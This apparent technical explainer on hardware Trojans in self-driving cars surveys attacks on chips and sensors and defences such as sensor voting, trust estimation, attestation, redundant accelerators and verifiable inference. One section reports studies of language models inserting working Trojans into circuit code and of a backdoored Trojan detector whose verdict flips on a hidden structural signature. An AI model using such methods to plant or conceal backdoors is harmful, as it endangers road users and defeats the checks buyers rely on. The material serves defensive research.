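The new method reduced false alarms for exchanged cells from 136 to 30 on the 90-nanometre chip and from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip. On the 40-nanometre chip they rose from 11 to 16, although the paper's introduction describes this result as an improvement. On the 65-nanometre chip they rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because the software misidentified bright spots as vias. The researchers recommend using the old and new methods together.

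The 2023 team made its changes at random, but a real attacker could choose cells that look alike. The 28-nanometre library contained five pairs of cells with different functions and the same via pattern. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one such pair each, and the closest pair in the 65-nanometre library had a similarity score of 0.97. In most of these pairs, one cell outputs 0 where the other outputs 1. Sharper images of the same kind would not help an examiner tell apart two cells whose vias are in the same places.

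The researchers showed in simulation that exchanging two cells in a 28-nanometre processor design, or three in a 65-nanometre one, disabled the check that keeps ordinary programs out of protected memory. They did not manufacture the altered processors. These Trojans have no trigger, so a functional test that tried to read protected memory would expose them. A Trojan with a trigger would need many more exchanged cells.

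Design houses can prevent these exchanges by not using the cells involved. Excluding nine cell types from the 28-nanometre design increased its area by only 0.013 per cent and its power consumption by only 0.022 per cent. The foundry could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would have to replace a cell that looks different. A car maker that commissions its own chip should ask for these cells to be excluded before manufacture, because this can't be done afterwards.

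Some Trojans do not change the visible shapes. A foundry can alter the doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts, so that part of a circuit always outputs 0 or always outputs 1. Detecting this change requires images of the contact layer, which cost about 16 times as much as images of a metal layer, according to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*.

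*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* recommends protecting the design files first and then avoiding cells that look alike. Functional and power tests come next because they are cheap, and imaging is for products that justify the expense. A maker of private cars would probably stop before imaging. A military vehicle or a large robotaxi fleet may justify imaging at least the most sensitive parts of a few chips from each production run.

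### AI that inserts and finds Trojans

Inserting a Trojan by hand takes time and a good understanding of the design. In *Unleashing GHOST*, Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues (2024) asked three language models to insert Trojans into the code of a small memory, an encryption circuit and a communication port. They assumed that the attacker was an integrator who had the code but no time to study it. GPT-4 produced working Trojans in 88.88 per cent of its attempts, or eight out of nine. A machine-learning detector missed every Trojan that the researchers could turn into a circuit.

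In the *TrojanWhisper* study, the same researchers then used language models to detect Trojans. They tested the models on 14 tampered versions of the same three kinds of circuit. The longest original circuit had 768 lines of code. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro found all 14 Trojans with no false alarms. When the researchers renamed the variables and rearranged the code, Gemini still found them all, while GPT-4o missed two. The models were better at locating the trigger than the payload.

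Every circuit in the test contained a Trojan, so a model that always answered "yes" would also have flagged all 14. The results therefore give little indication of how many false alarms clean code would produce. The circuits were also far smaller than a commercial accelerator.

Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so both studies probably understate what the models can do now. In 2026, *CITADEL* and the power-screening network from Thummala and colleagues gave defenders new tools. It is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Better language models may help attackers first, because an attacker in a design house already has the code, while the buyer of a finished chip usually does not.

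The detector can also contain a backdoor. In Pan and Mishra's *Design of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans*, the attacker, such as a cloud service, trains the detector for a customer. The researchers combined an ordinary detector, which was 98.5 per cent accurate, with a second network that looks for a secret signature in the circuit's structure. The attacker creates this signature by changing fewer than 25 gates without altering what the circuit does. When the second network finds the signature, the detector's verdict is reversed.

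The attack succeeded in up to 100 per cent of cases. With the smallest of the three networks tried as the second network, it reached that rate after about five changes to the circuit, but the rate then fluctuated by around ten percentage points. With the largest, it needed about 20 changes, but the rate was stable. The combined detector was almost as accurate as the original, so a customer who tested it on known Trojans would see little reason to reject it. Using a second detector from an unrelated supplier would make the attack harder, because the signature would have to evade both.

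### Split manufacturing

Two other measures aim to deny the foundry the information it needs to plan a Trojan. In split manufacturing, an advanced but untrusted foundry makes the transistors and some of the wiring, and a trusted one adds the rest. The first foundry can see the gates but not all the connections between them, so it should struggle to work out which gates to attack.

The missing wires are fairly easy to guess because layout software tends to place connected gates near each other. Yang and colleagues cite research that recovered up to 96 per cent of them. Even with splitting, the untrusted foundry still makes the storage cell that A2 attacks. Withholding even the lowest layer of wiring from that foundry might stop A2, but the trusted factory would then have to align a huge number of tiny connections. As of 2016, nobody had made a chip that showed this was practical.

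### Logic locking and the wrong key

Logic locking adds circuits that make a chip produce errors unless it has the correct secret key, which the design house loads after manufacture. Its main purpose is to stop a foundry from making and selling extra chips.

*Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which the foundry makes extra copies of a locked accelerator, loads a carefully chosen wrong key and sells the chips outside official channels. The key makes the accelerator misclassify one kind of input, such as a particular traffic sign, while it handles most others normally.

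This works because many locking schemes limit the damage from a wrong key. If every wrong key caused many errors, an attacker could rule out large numbers of keys with each test and soon find the right one. Two well-known schemes therefore corrupt only one input in 2ᵏ for a key of k bits. In a locked accelerator, the output of a neuron becomes

f(Σ g(xᵢwᵢ; k) + b),

where xᵢ are its inputs, wᵢ its weights, b a constant and f the function that produces its activation. With the correct key k, the locking function g leaves each product unchanged. With a wrong key, it corrupts products in a narrow range. The attacker searches for a key whose range matches values that mostly occur with the chosen kind of input.

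On the largest accelerator tested, which ran an image classifier called ResNeXt29, the chosen key reduced accuracy by 74 per cent for the targeted class and by an average of 1.7 per cent for the others. The foundry can do this without the training data or any change to the network, but it needs a correctly unlocked chip for comparison, which it can buy. Someone also has to load a network onto the extra chips.

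Imaging would not expose this attack, because the circuits match the layout. An ordinary accuracy test should expose it if the tester runs the network on the delivered chip and checks each class separately. The trigger is a whole class of input that the network already recognises, so the tester does not have to guess a secret marker. A car maker can also avoid the extra chips by buying only through authorised channels, but it should still ask who loads the keys, because a dishonest test facility could load the wrong key into genuine chips.

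## Limiting the damage while the vehicle is running

A Trojan that passed every test can still fail to cause harm on the road. The trigger may not reach it, another sensor or chip may produce conflicting output, or the car may be driving slowly enough to stop in time. Unlike factory tests, defences that work during driving don't require anyone to guess the trigger, because the attacker supplies it. But they have only seconds to act, and some give the attacker a new way to stop the car.

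### Keeping the trigger out

Wang and colleagues suggest metal casings against radio waves, opaque covers against lasers and sound-absorbing foam against ultrasound. Shielding works best when the sensor does not need the kind of signal that serves as the trigger. A brake-pedal sensor measures pressure, so its maker can seal it against light and sound without affecting its readings. A LiDAR has to admit light of its own wavelength, and the attack by Hallyburton and Pajic sends its trigger at that wavelength, so a cover that blocked the trigger would also block the light the sensor needs.

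A monitor could instead look for signs of a trigger. Wang and colleagues propose scanning the transducer's output for frequencies outside the normal range. The monitor would have to be placed before the sensor's filter, which removes such frequencies. They add that one of their recognition circuits changes the sensor's impedance when it activates, so a monitor with a trusted reference might detect the change. They report no detection rates for either method.

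### When voting works

Suppose a LiDAR measures an obstacle at 60 metres and a radar measures the same obstacle at 20. At least one is wrong, but the two readings do not show which. The car maker could program the car always to use the radar in such cases, but then the car would accept false distances from a Trojan in the radar. Using the shorter distance is safer, though a false short reading from either sensor could then stop the car.

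When two sensors disagree, a third can help show which one is wrong. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) gives a procedure for N sensors, of which an attacker controls at most q. The computer forms every group of N − q sensors, averages each group's readings and checks how far the readings lie from that average. It then uses the average of the group whose readings agree best. Suppose q is 1 and three sensors read 20.0, 20.4 and 60.0 metres. The first two readings lie 0.2 metres from their average, while the readings in any pair containing the 60.0 lie about 20 metres from theirs, so the car uses 20.2 metres.

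The procedure requires

N − 2q ≥ 1,

so that the chosen group always contains at least one untampered sensor. Two sensors cannot tolerate any tampering, three can tolerate one tampered sensor, and five can tolerate two. If two of the three sensors in the example reported 60 metres, the car would use 60.

Even when the condition holds, voting limits the error without removing it. If the honest sensors reported 20.0 and 20.4 metres and a tampered one reported 20.5, the car would average the two closest readings and use 20.45. That error is harmless, but an attacker may be able to cause a larger one when the honest readings vary by several metres.

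*Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* cites a proof that reliable detection is possible only if fewer than half of the sensors are malicious. The limit is stricter for two classic methods of combining measurements, whose worst-case guarantees hold only when at most a third of the sensors are faulty, according to *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022). An assessor should therefore ask which method the car uses as well as how many sensors it has.

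Voting also requires the sensors to measure the same thing. Voting between a camera, a radar and a LiDAR can check whether something is in the road and roughly how far away it is, but not whether a sign says "stop", because only the camera can read it. Extra cameras would help, unless they came from the same supplier and contained the same Trojan.

### Using time to find the faulty sensor

If a car has only two sensors and they disagree, it can check what each reported a moment ago. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes predicting the current scene from earlier fused data and the car's own movement. Since a barrel does not vanish between two frames, the LiDAR is more likely to be wrong if a barrel disappears from its data while the camera still detects it.

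The method can fail if a Trojan hides the barrel before either sensor has detected it. The prediction then contains no barrel, so the camera appears to be at fault when it detects one. Zhou and colleagues have not tested the method.

Tests of five published fusion methods give little reason to rely on ordinary fusion. The tests used eight kinds of disturbance to camera images and three to radar data. Even moderate disturbances to the camera images badly reduced accuracy, while the radar disturbances had much less effect. These methods depend so heavily on the camera that undisturbed radar data could not make up for disturbed camera images.

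They also suggest measuring disagreement relative to each sensor's normal uncertainty:

e = |d_c − d_r| / (σ_c + σ_r),

where d_c and d_r are the distances from the camera and the radar, and σ_c and σ_r are their uncertainties. Take a backdoor like *ShrinkBox*, which makes a car seem five metres further away. If the camera gives 30 metres with an uncertainty of 3, and the radar gives 25 with an uncertainty of 0.5, e is about 1.4. Two honest sensors could easily differ that much, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch the attack would also go off in normal driving.

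Agreement between sensors also does not prove that an object is real. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, added matching false objects to camera images and LiDAR data from 400 recorded scenes, and the perception software accepted 342 of them, or 85.5 per cent. They always added the camera and LiDAR parts together, so this figure does not show how much the camera part contributed. They also edited the data directly. On a real road, an outsider would have to aim a projector and a LiDAR spoofer at the same spot within about a tenth of a second, though a supplier of both sensors would not.

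### Trust estimation

Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, developed a system that gradually learns which data sources to trust. It combines data from several vehicles and roadside units at a junction. It first estimates which areas each source can see, so that it does not penalise a source for missing a pedestrian behind a lorry. It then compares what the source reported with what it should have seen.

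The system stores its trust in each unit as two running totals, α for evidence in the unit's favour and β for evidence against it. The average trust is

α / (α + β).

Suppose both totals start at 1 and eight reports turn out to be correct. Trust rises from 0.5 to 9/10, or 0.9. If the next report is false and counts once, trust falls to 9/11, or 0.82. The researchers give negative evidence extra weight. If the false report counts nine times, trust falls to 9/19, or 0.47. A unit therefore loses trust much faster than it gains it, and the system gives less weight to data from units with lower trust.

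They tested the method in simulated junctions with four units each:

| Attack | Result with trust estimation |
|---|---|
| One unit reports stationary false objects | 94% less of the error caused by the attack |
| Two units report moving false objects | 76% less error on average |
| One unit hides two real objects | The system soon distrusts the unit; the combined picture was accurate anyway, because other units saw the objects |

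The paper also states that the method detects compromised units "with near 90% accuracy". This figure comes from a score for how close the estimated trust is to the correct value, not from the share of compromised units that the method identifies.

The second result is surprising because half the units were compromised, so a simple majority vote could have failed. The method probably succeeded because the two compromised units did not coordinate, and the other units therefore contradicted each false object. Hallyburton and Pajic warn that coordinated attackers would be harder to detect, and that the method cannot check an object that only one unit can see.

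Both weaknesses also matter within a single car, which the study did not examine. Often only two or three of a car's sensors cover the same area, and identical implants in two of them could produce matching false data. The results are encouraging for connected fleets, but they do not show that a car can identify its own tampered LiDAR.

### Recognising a sensor by its noise

Small manufacturing differences give each sensor a slightly different noise pattern. In *NoiSense*, Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017) used these patterns to identify 44 sensors, most of them ultrasonic sensors or instruments from research water plants. Software trained on the patterns identified the right sensor 90 to 97 per cent of the time.

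In a car, such a fingerprint could reveal that a workshop had replaced a sensor without permission. It could also reveal a Trojan that holds the reading at a fixed value, because a constant reading contains no noise. But if the Trojan was already there when the car maker recorded the fingerprint, the fingerprint would include its effect on the noise. Even a Trojan added later might go unnoticed while dormant, since the dormant Trojans that Wang and colleagues built changed the amount of noise by less than 1 per cent.

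An attacker can also record a sensor's noise and replay it, or learn the pattern and add it to false readings. *NoiSense* proposes a challenge-response check against this, in which the system makes an unpredictable request that a recording cannot match. The researchers recorded their level sensors while the water was still, so that splashing would not mask the noise. A moving car vibrates constantly, so the check would probably work best when the car is parked.

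### What attestation proves about a chip

In attestation, a device computes a hash of its code (a short number that changes if the code changes) and signs it with a secret key. The car's computer compares the hash with an approved value. If they match and the key is still secret, the approved code was in the device's memory when it computed the hash. The check can also cover weights, calibration settings and the configuration file of an FPGA.

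Attestation cannot cover transistors, because they are not data in memory. An accelerator with an extra circuit can hold the right code and weights and still calculate the wrong result. The chip that Warnecke and colleagues altered replaces weights only after they leave the memory that attestation covers. A valid signature shows that the reply came from a chip holding the right key, which helps against substituted parts, but a chip altered by the foundry also holds the right key. If the tampered circuit also computes the hash, attestation may be unreliable even for the code.

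Attestation also fails to detect any backdoor that was already in the firmware when the manufacturer approved it. Sasaki and Shimada (2020), in *Towards a Backdoorless Network Architecture Based on Remote Attestation and Backdoor Inspection*, propose storing the hash in a signed certificate that also names the inspector, the inspection methods and their results. The network would admit a device only if its hash matched the one in a satisfactory certificate. They had not built the system, and it covers only software, but a car maker could ask for a similar record for sensor firmware.

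Hallyburton and Pajic would protect a sensor's firmware first, add attestation second and compare sensors with each other as a backup. That order makes sense for the kind of firmware malware they describe, but attestation adds little against altered circuits, and comparing sensors becomes more important.

### Running the model on a second chip

A car can repeat a calculation, although it cannot measure the same instant of traffic twice. If it sends every camera image to two accelerators that run the same network, it can detect an altered chip that changes a result, because the two outputs will differ.

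Comparing the outputs of two chips works well against HAMLOCK, because its edited network labels a marked stop sign correctly on an unaltered chip. When the attacker shows the marker on the road, both chips process it, and the unaltered one outputs "stop" while the altered one outputs "speed limit". The comparison also reveals replaced weights and flipped bits in one chip's memory, provided the second chip has its own memory and its own copy of the network.

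An ordinary backdoor in the neural network or a false camera image would still cause the same error on both chips. Running a different network on the second chip could catch the backdoor, but the two networks would disagree more often even without one.

The comparison has to allow for rounding differences between chips. Let sᵢ and s′ᵢ be the scores that the two chips give to class i. The car raises an alarm if

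|sᵢ − s′ᵢ| > τ

for any class, where τ is the largest difference that rounding should cause. A Trojan that stays within this limit can change the label only if the two highest scores are within 2τ of each other. Suppose τ is 0.02 and an honest chip gives "stop" 0.90 and "speed limit" 0.05. The Trojan would have to move the scores more than twenty times as far as the limit allows. Near-ties remain vulnerable, so the car should treat them as uncertain.

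A second accelerator of the same kind roughly doubles the cost and power consumption of this part of the computer. It adds little delay if both chips work at the same time. To save power, the second chip could check a random tenth of the frames. In the earlier stopping example, the attacker had to hide an obstacle for 2.2 seconds, or 22 frames. The chance of checking at least one of them is

1 − 0.9²² = 90 per cent,

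but the first check would often come too late to prevent a collision.

When two chips disagree, a small trusted processor can find out which one is wrong. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works as long as one of the two machines gives correct answers. The trusted processor finds the first step at which the machines disagree by repeatedly halving the part of the calculation it has to search, then repeats that step itself. For a calculation of a million steps, the search takes about 20 rounds. Both chips would have to follow identical arithmetic rules, because rounding differences would produce false disagreements.

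### Two sources and shared weak points

A second chip helps only if it does not contain the same implant. Suppose each part has a 0.1 per cent chance of having been tampered with. If the two parts come from independent sources, the chance that both are tampered with is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. If both come from one source that tampers with everything it ships or with nothing, the chance stays at one in 1,000.

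Most real cases lie somewhere between the two. The result depends on how likely the second part is to be tampered with, given that the first one is:

| Chance for the second part if the first is tampered with | Chance that both are |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% (shared source) | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a link between the two sources that is too weak for any assessor to measure can therefore cancel most of the benefit. Two brands of accelerator may come from the same foundry, contain the same purchased memory controller or depend on the same design software. A single workshop can also have access to both chips in a car. An attacker who knows that the car compares two chips has a reason to target both, and calculations based on chance do not include this.

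*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) points out that checking a car's sensors against messages from other vehicles fails if the attacker also controls the sensors. The paper calls for sensor attestation or for different types of sensor that a single attack cannot compromise at once.

Buying from two sources also nearly doubles the chance that at least one part is tampered with, from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The added risk is worth accepting if the car handles disagreements between the parts well, but not if any disagreement makes it stop.

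### Checking the arithmetic without repeating it

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and checking a product is much cheaper than computing it. Suppose an accelerator reports that the product of A and B is C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. In a method that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s, the checker picks a random column of numbers r and tests whether

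A(Br) = Cr.

This takes about 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ to compute the product the ordinary way. For n = 1,000, that is three million instead of a billion. If C is wrong and r consists of random zeros and ones, the test catches the error at least half the time. The chance that twenty independent tests all miss it is less than one in a million.

The checker needs its own copy of the weights, so that false weights inside the accelerator cause a mismatch. It also needs the intermediate results, which accelerators normally do not output. Finally, it must perform the steps between multiplications itself, because otherwise a Trojan could change a score after the last checked product.

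A stronger check is a cryptographic proof, which the machine running the network attaches to show that it did every step correctly. Others can check the proof without seeing the weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that many such proofs use a procedure called sumcheck for matrix multiplication. Sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round, the checker sends a random number that the machine could not have predicted, so a false claim is extremely unlikely to pass every round.

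Producing a proof takes far longer than checking it. Anchuri and colleagues put the usual overhead at 1,000 times the original calculation or more. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) reports 147.7 seconds to produce a proof for GPT-2, a small language model, compared with 0.095 seconds for the model's calculation. For image networks, *Hermes' Seal* (Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues, 2026) cites 20 to 30 seconds for VGG-16, and *ZKTorch* (2025) reports 6,270 seconds for ResNet-50, plus 63 seconds to check the proof. A car travelling at 35 mph covers more than 300 metres in 20 seconds.

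Proofs are getting faster to produce. Sanjaya and colleagues made proofs for image networks up to 3.25 times faster by splitting them into parts that run in parallel. Xia and colleagues list a vendor's figure of 53 tokens a second (0.019 seconds per token) for Gemma 4, a language model with 31 billion weights, on one data-centre GPU. At that speed, proofs for a vehicle may now be feasible, but there is no comparable figure for a camera network on a car's computer. For now, a second chip is the more practical choice, requiring one extra calculation per image.

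Proofs that take less computation guarantee less. Anchuri and colleagues check only randomly chosen paths through the network, which takes milliseconds and reliably exposes a substantially different model. A Trojan that changes one score is harder to detect. In a network that scores 43 kinds of traffic sign, a path that starts at a random output has a 1 in 43 chance of starting at the altered score. Hasan and colleagues need only 8 milliseconds to prove that a vehicle's reported data satisfy a set of public rules, such as a minimum confidence score, but a confident misreading of a stop sign could also satisfy those rules.

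### Keeping data secret from an untrusted chip

Some Trojans steal data instead of changing it. *Propelling Innovation to Defeat Data-Leakage Hardware Trojans* (Kwiat, Kulick and Ratazzi, 2024) describes RECORD, a design that lets an untrusted chip process data while hiding from it which data is real.

The untrusted chip contains two copies of the same circuit. One copy receives the true inputs and the other receives them with every 0 and 1 swapped. A separate trusted part generates a random bit r, which determines which copy receives the true inputs. If the true inputs are 1 and 0, the chip receives both (1, 0) and (0, 1). The trusted part then uses r to select the correct result.

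The researchers demonstrated RECORD with a circuit that cleans up noisy pictures from a drone. They gave a data-stealing Trojan full access to the untrusted part. With one random bit, objects in the stolen picture were still faintly visible, probably because flipping every bit hides the values but not which of them are equal. Using two random bits and four copies of the circuit disguised the picture better. The evidence for this is how the pictures look. Kulick's company holds a licence for the patents.

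In a small encryption circuit, the two-copy version needed 2.4 times the area and up to 3.4 times the power, and increased delay by up to 11 per cent. Such increases would be hard to accept for a whole accelerator. The researchers suggest protecting only the most sensitive part, such as the circuit that handles cryptographic keys, which could also make attestation more reliable.

RECORD does little directly for road safety. It may disrupt a trigger that depends on a particular sequence of inputs, but a Trojan that activates can still return a wrong result. Ordinary backup copies of a circuit can also weaken the secrecy RECORD provides, because identical data in several circuits stand out. The researchers therefore recommend putting such copies on separate chips.

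### Stopping safely without giving the attacker a brake

Once the car detects a disagreement, it has to decide what to do. Let p be the probability that a disputed obstacle is real, H the harm of hitting it and S the harm of stopping for nothing. Stopping is better if

pH > (1 − p)S.

If a collision is 100 times worse than a needless stop, the car should stop whenever p, the probability that the obstacle is real, exceeds about 1 per cent. This rule is sensible for accidental errors, but it also lets an attacker halt the car with an obstacle that is 99 per cent likely to be false.

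False alarms are another problem. A car that compares two results ten times a second makes 36,000 comparisons an hour. If one comparison in a million wrongly signals a fault, the car stops about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would make 360 needless stops a day. Requiring several disagreements in a row would prevent many of these stops, but would also delay the response to a real attack.

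Slowing down is often a better first response than stopping. With the same braking and reaction time as before, reducing speed from 35 to 20 mph shortens the stopping distance from 25 to about 10 metres. This gives the car more time to collect evidence and lets it make more use of short-range sensors. If the disagreement continues, the car can pull over where it is safe to stop. An attacker can still delay the car but is less likely to leave it stranded on a level crossing.

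Zhou and colleagues propose that a car rely on its radar when the camera seems unreliable, and on the camera when the radar does. An attacker with an implant in the radar could exploit this by dazzling the camera, so that the car depends on the tampered sensor. The car should therefore slow down whenever it can no longer check one sensor against another, even if the remaining sensor seems to be working properly.

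An assessor can use the following table to check whether the car has at least one suitable defence against each attacker in the threat model.

| Attacker | What can limit the damage | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious model owner | Maps and other sensors; a different network on a second chip | Running the same network twice; signs that only one network reads |
| Supplier with access to chip and model | The same network, independently converted, on an independent chip | A conversion tool or implant common to both chips |
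| Chip maker who never sees the model | An independent chip; checks of the multiplications; RECORD against data theft | A foundry or purchased circuit block common to both chips |
| Workshop or transit tamperer | Attestation for code and settings; noise fingerprints for replaced sensors; cross-checks | Altered circuits that leave the code intact; tampering before anyone recorded the reference |
| Attacker who disturbs untampered hardware | A second chip with separate memory; repeated checks of code and weights | Control of the computer that compares the results |
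| Sender of a trigger | Shielding; cross-checks; slowing down early | A signal that the sensor has to admit; repeated disagreements that halt the car |
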